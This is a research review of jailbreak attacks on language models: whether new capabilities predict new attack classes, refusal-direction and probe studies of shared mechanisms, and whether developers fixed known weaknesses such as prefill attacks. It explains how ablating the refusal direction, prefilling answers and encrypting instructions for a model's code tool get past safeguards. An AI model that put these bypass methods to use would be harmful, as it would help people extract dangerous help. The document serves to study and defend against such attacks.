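Models that write out their reasoning before they answer gave attackers another target. In 2025, researchers found that harmful content could appear in the reasoning that some models display, where a safeguard on the final answer would miss it. Carlini and colleagues had observed in 2023 that a model that begins a reply with harmful text tends to continue it. Reasoning is also text that the model continues, but the connection to their observation about replies is made in hindsight.

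Iyer and colleagues discuss a different attack on reasoning models that makes them waste computation. One version increased the number of tokens 46-fold. This is not a jailbreak, since the attacker gets no harmful help, but defenders could have foreseen it from ordinary software security. The targets in Iyer and colleagues' grid come from STRIDE, an older checklist of software threats that included denial of service.

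### Encrypted instructions in August 2026

A recent attack combines encryption, an old way to hide instructions, with models' newer ability to run code. According to SecurityWeek's *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini*, the security company Adversa AI found that an attacker could encrypt an instruction and have the model decrypt it with its own tool for running code. The guardrail receives only the encrypted text, which it cannot interpret. The instruction can also reach an AI agent through a web page, which makes the attack a prompt injection.

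Attackers had been hiding requests in codes since 2023, but only in codes the model could decode by itself. A model that can run programs can decode much more. Neither Wei and colleagues' 2023 warning about weak filters nor Ball and colleagues' 2025 theorem covered models that decode requests by running programs, but both gave testers reason to check whether a model, using everything available to it, could decode requests that the guardrail could not.

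Adversa reported the attack to Grok's developer on 3 June. When Adversa published, it had received no reply and the attack still worked on Grok. The attack had become less successful on Gemini by August, and Adversa did not know why.

### The cases compared

| Attack | First public report | What had changed | Earlier account and how specific it was | Defence ready | Label (editorial judgement) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
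| Optimised suffixes | July 2023 | Better search programs | Text triggers (2019); conjecture that a better search might work (June 2023) | No | Forecast |
| Encodings | Early 2023 | Models could read more codes | General cause, published after the first attacks | No | Later fit |
| Rare languages | October 2023 | Models could answer in more languages | General cause (July 2023), with translation named but not the languages | No | Forecast |
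| Many examples | April 2024 | Context windows grew at least 250-fold | Theorem on prompt length (April 2023); version with few examples (October 2023) | Partly | Implication |
| Images | June 2023 | Image input | A decade of attacks on image classifiers, with the same search method | No | Implication |
| Audio | By June 2025 | Audio input | Warning that named audio but no method (June 2023) | Unclear | Forecast |
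| Visible reasoning | 2025 | Models displayed their reasoning | Finding about harmful openings (2023), not applied to reasoning | Unclear | Later fit |
| Encrypted instructions | August 2026 | Models could run code | Warning about weak filters (2023); theorem (2025); neither about code tools | Not on Grok | Implication |

The most specific warnings left the least time to prepare. The conjecture about suffixes came one month before the corresponding attack and the passage on translation three months before, which is hardly enough time to build and test a defence. Wolf and colleagues' theorem came a year before many-example attacks, and the warning about weak filters came three years before the encrypted instructions. That was plenty of time, but developers would have had to work out what to test.

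### How hindsight improves the record

This record makes prediction look easier than it was. Each row pairs an attack that worked with an earlier paper chosen in hindsight because it fits. A defender in 2023 had to consider all the papers, including those that pointed to attacks that nobody ever got to work.

Almost anything that happens later can also seem to support a broad explanation. *From LLMs to MLLMs* (2024) uses Wei and colleagues' two causes to explain attacks on models that read images, but it appeared a year after the first such attacks. Shida and colleagues count their combination of familiar techniques as a confirmation of mismatched generalisation, arguing that a combination lies further from the safety training than its parts do. Both explanations are plausible, but such cases are weak evidence for an account this broad.

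Revised papers can make a prediction look older than it is, so anyone scoring predictions has to check which version of a paper contains them. The May 2024 version of the paper by Wei, Wang and colleagues contains a theorem about how many harmful examples an attacker needs. As in Wolf and colleagues' result, if harmful behaviour is made much rarer, the attacker needs only a few more examples. The theorem would be an excellent forecast of many-example attacks if it dated from October 2023, when the paper first appeared, but the May 2024 version came a month after the attack.

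Some researchers helped to bring about the attacks they had predicted. Wei and colleagues used their two causes to design new jailbreaks, and two of the researchers behind the conjecture on suffixes helped to prove it right. These are still successful predictions, and arguably the most useful kind, because the researchers found the weakness and told the developers before publishing. But the success rate then depends partly on which predictions researchers chose to pursue.

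### Whether each new capability opens a class of attack

In seven of the eight cases, models had gained an ability, a new kind of input or a new kind of output before the attack. Mao and colleagues describe a similar progression, from attacks on text models to attacks on models that take images and audio, and then on agents with tools and memory. In Iyer and colleagues' collection, attacks that aim to control tools and actions grew from 5% of distinct attacks in the second half of 2023 to 16% in the first half of 2026, while those that aim at harmful output fell from 92% to 74%. These shares reflect what researchers chose to study as well as what attackers could do.

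The rule that each new capability opens a class of attack would still have missed optimised suffixes, which came from a better search method. It also would not have predicted that an existing attack could weaken as models improve, as role play did. In Wei and colleagues' tests, two popular role-play prompts each worked on 97% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, but on only 75% and 50% of requests to the more capable GPT-4.

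Some abilities give attackers no advantage. GPT-4 reads Italian well, but translating harmful requests into Italian worked for only 0.6% of them, slightly less often than leaving them in English. A better version of the rule would cover only the abilities that safety training and guardrails have missed. A developer would have to find these with the kind of inventory needed for mismatched generalisation.

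### Predicted attacks that came to little

Nobody knows how often the rule produces false alarms. Suppose that someone in 2023 had listed 40 abilities that models were about to gain and predicted a class of attack for each, and that ten of these classes became serious. Someone who looked back only at the serious attacks would count ten successes and miss the 30 false alarms. A defender who prepared equally for all 40 would have put three-quarters of their effort into attacks that never became serious.

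Wei and colleagues tested many disguises that safety training might not cover, so their experiments provide a small sample of weak predictions. Replacing letters with similar-looking numbers worked on three of 32 requests to GPT-4 and none to Claude v1.3. Removing the vowels worked on five requests to GPT-4 and two to Claude. Asking for text in the style of a well-known website worked on 12 requests to GPT-4 but none to Claude, so that prediction was useful for GPT-4's developer but a false alarm for Claude's.

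It is also hard to tell when a prediction has failed. Without a deadline, a predicted attack that has not appeared could still appear later, as could attacks in the 106 categories for which Iyer and colleagues found no reported attack. Counting a prediction as correct once a matching attack is published is a lenient test, since researchers can show that an attack works without anyone using it to do harm.

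### What a developer could build

The rule is most useful for deciding when to look for weaknesses. A developer knows about a new ability before outsiders do, and can test it before release. The cases suggest some of these tests. Before adding image input, a developer could have run the existing attack programs for image classifiers. Before lengthening the context window, it could have measured how quickly extra examples raised the probability of a harmful answer. Yong and colleagues recommend testing safeguards in many more languages.

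The theory also suggests a defence against encrypted instructions. A guardrail could check the code tool's output as well as the user's input, since the output would contain the decrypted instruction. This is an inference from how the attack works, not a tested result, and an attacker would probably look for a way to make the decrypted text look harmless.

Knowing which ability creates a weakness does not always show how to fix it. Anthropic notes that the simplest way to prevent many-example attacks entirely would be to limit the context window, but that would lose the benefit of longer inputs. Knowing the ability also does not help a developer choose between designs. Carlini and colleagues found that one of their image-reading models was about ten times as vulnerable as the others, although all of them worked in similar ways.

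A defence built for one ability may also stop working when the model gains another. Some guardrails extract any text from an image and check it for malicious instructions. The chip company NVIDIA warns that these are becoming ineffective, because newer models can reason about pictures directly, so an attacker no longer has to write the instruction out. Developers therefore need to retest existing guardrails whenever a model gains a new ability.

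## Whether different attacks exploit the same weakness inside the model

Retesting after every new ability would be less work if one repair inside the model protected it against many attack families. For example, optimised suffixes, role play and persuasion might all switch off the same part of the model. Strengthening that part could then also stop families that nobody has invented yet, as advocates of predictive defence hope. If each family has its own mechanism, developers must find the mechanisms one at a time, often after an attack has revealed them. There could also be a few mechanisms that each explain several families.

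### The refusal direction

The leading candidate for a shared mechanism is the refusal direction, which Arditi and colleagues described in 2024. To find it, researchers run the model on harmful requests and on harmless ones, and average the activations for each set. At a given layer, the refusal direction is the difference between the averages:

$$r = \bar{h}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}_{\text{harmless}}$$

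Yu and colleagues remove the direction by giving every prompt the harmless average along $r$ and leaving the rest of its activations alone:

$$h' = h - (\hat{r}\cdot h)\,\hat{r} + (\hat{r}\cdot \bar{h}_{\text{harmless}})\,\hat{r}$$

Here $h$ is the prompt's activations and $\hat{r}$ is $r$ scaled to length one. If harmful requests typically score 8 along the direction and harmless ones score 1, the edit changes a harmful request's score from 8 to 1. The model can still process the request but loses its main internal sign that the request is harmful. On Gemma 7B, this edit raised the share of harmful answers from 28.7% to 92.8%.

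The team then checked whether jailbreaks have a similar effect. They used optimised suffixes (GCG), the genetic search AutoDAN, handwritten jailbreaks, and PAIR, in which a language model keeps rewriting the request. On all three models tested, successful attacks shifted the activations in roughly the same direction as the edit did, and the match was far closer than chance would explain. When the team left the attack in the prompt but restored the score along $r$ to its usual value for harmful requests, all four attacks became much less successful.

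*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) found the same pattern with six attacks, which weakened the refusal direction by up to 83%.

These results show that the attacks have a common effect, but the effect could have several causes. A successful jailbreak ends with the model not refusing, so we would expect a weak refusal signal however the attack worked. The restoration test is similarly limited, because adding the refusal direction makes a model refuse even harmless requests, so restoring it might stop almost any attack.

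### Training a model to refuse without the direction

Yu and colleagues used the edit in a method called ReFAT, which reduces the computation needed for adversarial training. ReFAT fine-tunes the model to refuse harmful requests while randomly removing the refusal direction during some of the training, so the model has to learn to recognise harm from other information. Because training changes the activations, ReFAT recalculates the direction every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. The training data also includes ordinary requests with helpful answers, to limit over-refusal.

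The table gives attack success rates before and after this training.

| Attack | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised suffixes (GCG) | 27.1% to 13.3% | 63.5% to 16.6% | 61.4% to 11.6% |
| Repeated rewriting (PAIR) | 29.9% to 11.5% | 69.7% to 21.8% | 38.4% to 8.8% |
| AutoDAN | 2.1% to 0.9% | 77.4% to 28.5% | 13.0% to 6.5% |
| Handwritten jailbreaks | 7.1% to 5.5% | 72.9% to 6.5% | 26.2% to 9.9% |
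| Removal of the refusal direction | 53.3% to 10.4% | 85.6% to 21.1% | 92.8% to 18.8% |

In a control that trained on the same requests without removing the direction, the suffix attack still succeeded 28.3% of the time on Llama and 54.7% on Gemma, so the removal itself made a large difference. The training data contained no examples of the four attacks, so the results are fairly good evidence that one repair can protect against several families of attack. Over-refusal hardly changed on Llama and Gemma, but the share of harmless, risky-sounding requests that Mistral answered fell from 92.4% to 88.4%.

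Suffixes succeeded 9.1% of the time against a version of Llama with latent adversarial training, less often than against the ReFAT version. Yet the adversarially trained version gave harmful answers 45% of the time when the team removed its refusal direction. This complicates the explanation that suffixes imitate that removal, since a model can evidently become more robust to suffixes without becoming robust to the removal itself. Coalson and Hong left ReFAT out of their own comparison because it had no official implementation and they could not reliably reproduce its published results.

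The suffixes that still worked often pushed the model into Italian or a colloquial form of English. Yu and colleagues had calculated the direction from standard English requests, and they recommend calculating it from more varied language. This failure resembles mismatched generalisation, except that the defence, rather than the original safety training, fails to cover these forms of language.

### Jailbreaks that transfer between models

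If jailbreaks exploited accidental quirks of each model, few should work on more than one. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested whether jailbreaks transfer between 20 models with public weights, which form 380 pairs of an original and a target model. They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, producing 10,329 prompts, and collected ten responses to each prompt from each model.

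The team compared two models' internal representations by running both on 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they listed the 100 others with the closest activations in each model, then measured how much the two lists overlapped. When two models were similar, a jailbreak's strength on one was always a good predictor of whether it would work on the other. This was also true of some dissimilar pairs, so similarity isn't the whole explanation.

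Angell and colleagues then made models more similar on purpose. They trained one model only on another's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. For one pair, the similarity score rose from 0.28 to 0.42, meaning the average number of shared neighbours rose from about 44 in 100 to 59. Jailbreaks that worked on the trained model then worked better on the model it had imitated, and the same happened with the other two pairs. The team concludes that jailbreaks exploit representations that models share.

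The experiment is good evidence that some weaknesses come from how models represent text in general, but it doesn't show that different attacks exploit the same weakness. Two models could share ten separate weaknesses, one for each of ten attack families, and jailbreaks would still transfer between them.

Even models that developers train in the same way do not share all their weaknesses. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave 75 small base models the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order each time. The base models came from 25 collections of training text, with three separate training runs on each. The team then measured how often each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts avoided a refusal from each resulting model.

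| What two models had in common | Correlation between their weaknesses |
|---|---|
| The same base model | 0.984 |
| The same training text, but separate runs | 0.811 |
| Only the safety training | 0.779 |

A correlation of 0.779 between models trained on different text is still high, partly because nearly all models refuse the plainest requests and comply with the strongest jailbreaks. But the most successful of 91 jailbreak templates on one model was also the most successful on a model from a separate run only 27% of the time, compared with 67% for two models built on the same base. A developer who ranks weaknesses on one version of a model may therefore have to rank them again after retraining from scratch. The models had only one billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

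### Probes that fail on other attacks

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to find out what information they contain. A linear probe, like the one in Anthropic's guardrail, uses only a weighted sum of the activations, while a non-linear probe can also use combinations, such as two activations that matter only when both are high.

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, used probes to look for a feature common to all successful jailbreaks. They collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts based on 35 attack methods and 300 harmful requests, and trained the probes to predict from the activations at the end of the prompt whether an attempt would succeed. When the training data included the attack method, the probes were right more than 80% of the time on three models and at least 70% of the time on two others.

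The team then retrained the probes, each time leaving out one of the ten most successful jailbreak methods, and tested them on the missing method. Average accuracy ranged from 41% to 79%, depending on the model and the type of probe. Ministral 8B, which had no safety fine-tuning, had the highest averages, and no other model averaged more than 64%. Non-linear probes did no better overall than linear ones. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreak methods exploit different features of the prompt.

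Non-linear features mattered more when the team used the probes to change the models' behaviour. With their activations unchanged, the five models complied with 21% of plain harmful requests on average. Shifting the activations towards what a linear probe associated with success raised this to 27.8%, and using a small neural network as the probe raised it to 41%. Shifting them the other way reduced compliance to 15.2% with the linear probe and 4.8% with the neural network. A single direction therefore probably misses something that affects whether a model complies. However, a second type of non-linear probe raised compliance less than the linear one did, so the advantage depends on the probe's design.

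When a probe fails on a new attack method, the features it learned do not carry over to that method, but the methods may still have something in common that the probe missed because it learned a shortcut. In an earlier version of the study, limited to Gemma 7B, Kirch, Field and Casper found that activations cluster by attack method. The methods also had very different success rates. A prompt with five invented exchanges succeeded 83% of the time, while the median was 4%.

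Suppose one jailbreak method succeeds 90% of the time and another 10%. A probe that only detects which method was used will predict success correctly about 90% of the time on these two, but it will be no use for predicting whether a third will succeed. This would be true even if all three methods worked by weakening the same refusal signal. Kirch and colleagues accept that there may be universal features their probes could not find.

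The failure still matters to developers who want to use a probe as a guardrail. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, a probe in the middle layers blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful prompts but none of 300 prompts from adaptive attacks. The highest score among those 300 was well below the threshold for blocking.

### A common effect with different causes

In work supporting a shared refusal direction, Yu and colleagues measured a signal that weakens when an attack succeeds. Kirch and colleagues used probes to test whether the signs of success for some attacks also predict success for others. The two sets of findings are compatible because they concern different questions. The studies examined activations in different ways and mostly in different models, but both studied Gemma 7B and included optimised suffixes and AutoDAN, so differences between models and attacks cannot fully explain why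 their findings differ.

The findings may be compatible if attacks affect the model differently in its earlier layers but similarly in its later ones. A role-play prompt might make refusal less likely even though the model still represents the request as harmful, while a cipher might prevent it from forming that representation. Both would result in a weak refusal signal. A probe could then detect the early differences between attacks, while the refusal direction would reflect their shared later effect.

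The refusal signal is more complicated than one direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports regions of activations, with up to five dimensions, in which every direction controls refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found a different direction for each of 11 types of refusal, but also a core of features common to all of them. A developer who protects only one direction may leave others for an attacker to use, though five dimensions are few compared with the thousands in a model's activations.

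### An experiment to separate the explanations

In a better test, researchers would try to undo each attack's effect at different points in the same model, using only what they had learned from other attacks. They would choose at least ten attack families, including ciphers and code, and pair every successful jailbreak with the same request stated plainly. For each family, they would measure how the attack shifts the activations at each layer, both while the model reads the prompt and while it writes the answer.

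Researchers would then leave out one family of attacks and estimate the shift common to the rest. Next, they would run an attack from the omitted family and reverse that shift at one point at a time. The three explanations predict different results.

| Explanation | Reversing the common shift early | Reversing it late |
|---|---|---|
| One mechanism throughout | Stops the missing attack | Stops the missing attack |
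| Different beginnings, common end | Fails | Stops the missing attack |
| Separate mechanisms throughout | Fails | Fails |

The researchers would also have to make the same change to harmless requests in the same jailbreak format. If the model refused those too, the change would only be forcing refusals, not restoring the model's ability to recognise harm. Testing random changes of the same size would show whether any disturbance that large stops the attack. They would also need to repeat the experiment on separately trained models, because weaknesses vary so much between training runs.

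*Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) calculated the average shift that each class of jailbreak caused in the model's internal activations, then subtracted that shift while the model processed jailbreaks of other classes. This often made the attacks fail, even when the shift came from optimised suffixes and the other prompts were readable text. The similarity between shifts was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6, on a scale where 1 means the same direction, which suggests that the shifts were partly shared and partly specific to each class.

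### Work in 2026 on where attacks diverge

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest attempt to compare attacks at different stages. It separates whether the model recognises harm from whether it is about to refuse, two signals that a single refusal direction can mix. On Llama 3.1 8B, it measures both signals for three attacks, first at the end of the prompt and then during the answer.

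| Attack | Harm signal after the prompt | Refusal signal after the prompt | During the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role play as an unrestricted character | Present | Suppressed | Both signals strong |
| Repeated rewriting (PAIR) | Suppressed | Present | Both signals strong |
| Request hidden in a coding task (CodeAttack) | Suppressed | Suppressed | Both signals weaker |

Inside the model, the role-play and rewriting attacks start out different and become similar, while the coding attack remains different from both. The role-play result fits Wei and colleagues' theory of competing objectives, since the model recognises the harm but does not refuse. The coding result fits mismatched generalisation, since the model does not recognise the request as harmful when it is written as code. Rewriting is harder to explain, because the model complies even though its refusal signal is present. Three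 attacks are too few to show how common each pattern is, and these measurements do not establish what caused the model to comply.

*Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (Yin, Han and Li, 2026) provides causal evidence for part of this account. Attention heads are the components that carry information from one token to another. Successful attacks suppressed a small group of these heads, mostly in the early layers, while other signs of harm remained active in the middle layers. When the researchers weakened eight of the suppressed heads in Llama 3 8B, the rate of harmful answers to requests that the model normally refused rose from 0% to 95%. Weakening 21 random heads raised it to only 4%.

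Yin and colleagues say that this is one way to bypass refusal, not necessarily the only one. Their analysis used only successful attacks on requests the model would otherwise refuse, which left 176 of about 10,000 attempts on Llama 3. The surviving harm signals could help a guardrail, but defenders can't rely on being able to read such signals, as shown by the probe that missed all 300 adaptive attacks.

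### How far a shared repair reaches

Based on their measurements, Chua and colleagues fine-tuned the model so that harmful content activates both signals together, whether it appears in the prompt or the answer. An attack that suppresses only one signal should then no longer work. The table gives attack success rates for Llama 3.1 8B, with ordinary refusal training on the same data for comparison.

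| Attack | Before | Ordinary refusal training | Linked signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated rewriting (PAIR) | 47.0% | 4.7% | 6.0% |
| Persuasion | 65.5% | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| Nested fiction (DeepInception) | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| Coding task (CodeAttack) | 35.0% | 45.5% | 29.0% |

Linking the signals helped with three attacks much more than with the coding task. But ordinary training did about as well against rewriting and persuasion, so much of the improvement probably came from the data. The clearer benefit was that the model refused only 3.5% of harmless requests worded to sound risky, compared with 23.9% after ordinary training. Chua and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew about the repair.

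They attribute the weak result on the coding task to there being no harm signal to strengthen. Adding preference training reduced the attack's success rate to 6%, so the weakness can be repaired, but over-refusal rose to 10%.

Coalson and Hong tried to make refusal less dependent on any one direction. Their program finds a refusal direction, removes it and trains the model to refuse without it, then repeats the process with all the earlier directions still removed. After ten rounds, Llama 3 8B answered only 1% of harmful requests with all ten directions removed. When the training removed just the latest direction each time, the model answered 97% in the same test, because it could keep relying on the earlier directions.

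After the full training, six attacks had an average success rate of 1.6% across five models, even though three of the attacks adapted their prompts to the repaired models. Latent adversarial training did almost as well, at 2.1%, but caused more over-refusal. The attacks weakened the new directions by different amounts, and none suppressed all of them.

The shared weak point may result from how developers train refusals. In a case study of one small model, *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) linked the concentrated refusal direction to training examples with similar openings. More varied openings could spread refusal over more directions and make it harder to remove. If this holds for larger models, developers could reduce the weakness before any attack exploits it, but attacks on the next model might then have less in common.

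Repairs of refusal seem to work least reliably when the form of the request hides the harm. The coding task and the suffixes that changed the model's language are two examples. Another is an exception in Coalson and Hong's tests, an attack that reverses the order of the words, which still succeeded 21.5% of the time on Gemma 2 9B. Jailbreaks of frontier models often disguise requests in this way. All the repairs described here were tested on models with public weights and at most 72 billion parameters, so their effect on frontier models is unknown.

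## Whether a weakness known in advance gets repaired

A repair protects people only once developers build it into the models they use. The case for predicting attacks depends on developers doing this when they learn about a weakness. Several weaknesses have been public for years, so we can check whether developers have repaired them.

### A weakness public since 2023

In a prefill attack, the attacker writes both the request and the opening of the model's answer, and the model continues from there. Researchers showed in 2023 that this worked on early open models, whose weights anyone can download.

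A language model picks each token on the basis of everything before it, including its own answer so far. If $x$ is the request and $\hat{y}_{1:k}$ are the attacker's $k$ opening tokens, the model picks the next token from

$$y_{k+1} \sim P(\,\cdot \mid x,\, \hat{y}_{1:k})$$

Safety training often makes a model very likely to refuse at the start of its response to a harmful request, but has much less effect once an answer has begun. Suppose a model opens with a refusal 995 times in 1,000 and completes the harmful answer the other five times, so it complies 0.5% of the time. If an attacker writes a compliant opening for the model, it will usually continue the answer as it did in those five cases, and compliance rises to nearly 100% without any change to the model.

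Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, tried 23 kinds of opening on recent open models from six developers. They used 179 harmful requests, mainly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and counted an attack as successful only if two automated judges agreed that the answer gave strong help. Against most of the large models, the best single kind of opening succeeded on more than 90% of requests. Trying five versions of every kind succeeded on almost all requests for nearly every model, and on 75% for the most resistant one. Larger models were generally no more robust than smaller ones.

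Trying everything took 115 attempts per request, enough to get harmful answers from some models even without prefilling. In 115 plain attempts, an updated version of DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful answer for 83% of requests. Kimi-K2-Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, provides clearer evidence about prefilling because it was among the models most likely to refuse plain requests, yet the best opening still worked more than 90% of the time. Moonshot therefore had public evidence of this weakness in one of its own models in February 2026.

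### FAR.AI's tests in May and November

In May, researchers at FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro with requests about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model refused every plain request. The table gives the results of three attacks.

| Attack | Success rate | Attacker's time | What the attacker had to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak published for DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 15 minutes | The user's message |
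| Claim of special authority | 99.6% | 45 minutes | The user's message and the operator's standing instructions |
| Prewritten opening | 99.6% | 150 minutes | Both of these and the start of the answer |

The first attack, which worked unchanged, had circulated on social media. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, according to *Security Stress Test*. The post omits the number of requests and how the team judged the answers. Nor can readers tell from it why the old jailbreak still worked: DeepSeek may have overlooked it, tried and failed to fix it, or decided not to try.

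The researchers used DeepSeek's own online service. DeepSeek could have screened inputs and outputs there, or stopped users from writing the start of the model's answer, so the fact that the weights are public does not explain the failure.

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro did no better in November. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, report that the model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but with up to 99.4% when they wrote the opening of its answer. They used the same short text for chemical, biological and cyber attacks, so an attacker would not need to adapt it to each request. The compliance rate does not show whether the answers were accurate.

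Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data to limit misuse. This precaution does not depend on knowing the attack in advance, because no jailbreak can extract an ability the model lacks. But most of the ability remained. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 81% of tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the cuts and 33.3% for the earlier Kimi K3. Kimi K3's safeguards had also allowed it to help develop exploits, according to a British and American evaluation published by NIST, the US standards agency.

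### What effort has achieved

Other developers have made known attacks much harder to use. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. Finding a universal jailbreak for biological misuse took 10 minutes on the earlier system and more than seven hours on the later one, about 40 times as long. A publicly known attack was enough for the earlier system, but the later one required a new attack.

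AISI still found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. It attributes the progress mainly to the work developers put into their safeguards, since more capable models were not much harder to break. In a public competition, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack.

A comparison of four developers' models supports this. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) combined 67 mostly public attack techniques, including role play, encodings and fabricated conversations. They tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by an experienced attacker, using two smaller rounds to eliminate weak ones before the full test. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of 72 requests in one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or hacking.

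| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000, if one exists |

All four developers could have read about most of these techniques, so knowledge of the attacks can't explain why 77% of the expert's combinations worked on Grok 4.5 and none worked on the two strongest models.

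The zeros are less reassuring than they look, because the automated judge missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks when the team checked it against human labels. At that rate, a combination that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69%, below the threshold. The team also left out all attacks that adapt to the model's replies.

*A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tried four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests. The two models stopped nearly all the fixed disguises, and most of the successful attacks came from adaptive searches, which adjust the attack as they go. Anthropic had evidently blocked the simple form of a known family of attacks without removing the weakness that a persistent attacker exploits.

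OpenAI had a similar experience with GPT-5.6. The security company Penligent reports that, according to the model's system card (OpenAI's account of its own tests), AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before launch. Some took only hours to develop. OpenAI fixed the reported attacks, but AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones. OpenAI reports that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, responds more safely to difficult requests from real use and from human attackers, and needlessly refuses fewer requests.

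### Why the figures are hard to compare

These results measure different things, even where they use the same units.

| Source | What it measured | Result | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Expert time to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse | 10 minutes, then over 7 hours | Two unnamed systems, possibly from different developers |
| Timm and colleagues | Cost of a random search with a ready-made toolkit | $58 to over $14,000 | No adaptive attacks |
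| *Security Stress Test* | Attacker's time for each of three attacks | 15 to 150 minutes | Unknown number of requests |
| OpenAI | Safety of a new model's answers relative to the previous model's | Improvement | No attack time or cost |

The 40-fold increase may partly reflect a difference between developers. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, who leads AISI's team of attackers, said that recent models from different developers took anywhere from about 30 minutes to five hours to break. The time varies even more with the type of harm. One model took about five hours to break for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests, and its developer could truthfully quote either figure.

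Later tests are hard to compare with the earlier ones. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI's team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. The earlier test took seven hours for biological misuse, but hacking is usually less protected, so six hours could be a considerable improvement.

Davies calls attack time a "pretty rough metric" and says his team develops more sophisticated attacks whenever defenders make progress. A new model that takes as long to break as the last one may still have much better safeguards, if the attackers have also become much better. To find out how much the safeguards improved, AISI would have to run its current tools on the older model as well.

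The length of a single search also depends on luck. If a team had the same chance of success in every hour, a search that takes seven hours on average would take less than one hour 13% of the time and more than 15 hours 12% of the time. A difference of a few hours between two models therefore means little unless several teams attack each one.

In system cards, developers usually compare a new model with their own previous one. OpenAI's comparison shows that its safeguards improved, but not whether GPT-6 Astra is harder to break than another company's model.

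### Why known weaknesses persist

One reason a developer may leave a known weakness unrepaired is over-refusal: they may judge that the fix would block too many legitimate requests. This is a particular problem in software security, where strict safeguards also interrupt legitimate work. The trade-off can change over time, and OpenAI reports improving both sides at once.

The amount of compute that defenses need is probably becoming less important, judging by Anthropic's much more efficient classifiers, but some protection still requires extra compute. Timm and colleagues note that models are generally harder to jailbreak when they reason longer before answering, and the developer has to run that longer reasoning on harmless requests too.

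Other weaknesses come from abilities that users want. Prefilling exploits a model's tendency to continue a text consistently, which it needs in order to write. Programmers also use prefilling legitimately, for example to make an answer start in a particular format. Kien Do of Trend Micro quotes an OpenAI engineer who called the feature "super nice" but said the company had no plans to offer it. OpenAI thus avoids the attack on its own service by withholding a useful feature, but its models still have the tendency that the attack exploits.

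A developer can sometimes keep the ability and still block its misuse. Timm and colleagues recommend also monitoring the reasoning a model writes before answering, to catch disguised answers. The user does not see this reasoning, so the model doesn't have to write it in the style the user requested, and the guardrail may be able to read the model's plan there in plain language.

Some developers seem to invest less in security. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* states that every weakness FAR.AI found belongs to a known class for which defences exist, and concludes that security is "a choice, not a limit of technology". That conclusion is slightly too strong, because outsiders cannot see what a developer tried, and the strongest safeguards took more than a year of repeated testing and improvement, so a company that started late could not match them immediately. Still, Grok's record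 suggests selective effort. Expert combinations produced ten universal jailbreaks for biological misuse on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, while the number stayed about the same or rose in the other four areas.

Users of open models can undo the developer's repairs. University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be 'used at scale'* (2026) reports that researchers defeated the built-in safeguards of all 21 popular open models they tested. A developer could train a model to withstand prefilling and still not stop someone who alters its weights.

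These reasons overlap. Moonshot and DeepSeek both publish their weights, which limits what any safeguard can achieve. That may be why they invest less in safeguards, even on their own services, where a guardrail would still protect against users who lack the hardware to run such large models themselves.

### What advance warning would change

An early warning gives a developer time and a reason to look in a particular place, but it helps with some of these obstacles much more than others.

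| Obstacle | What an early warning would allow | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Over-refusal | Collecting harmless examples and tuning the guardrail before launch | Requests that are useful to both honest and malicious users |
| Computing cost | Designing a cheaper check | Some extra cost for every request |
| Link to a useful ability | Deciding whether to offer a feature before users depend on it | The ability itself |
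| Lack of investment | Little, unless customers or governments demand action | The developer's priorities |
| Users can remove safeguards | Leaving dangerous material out of the training data, or not publishing the weights | Copies that people have already downloaded |

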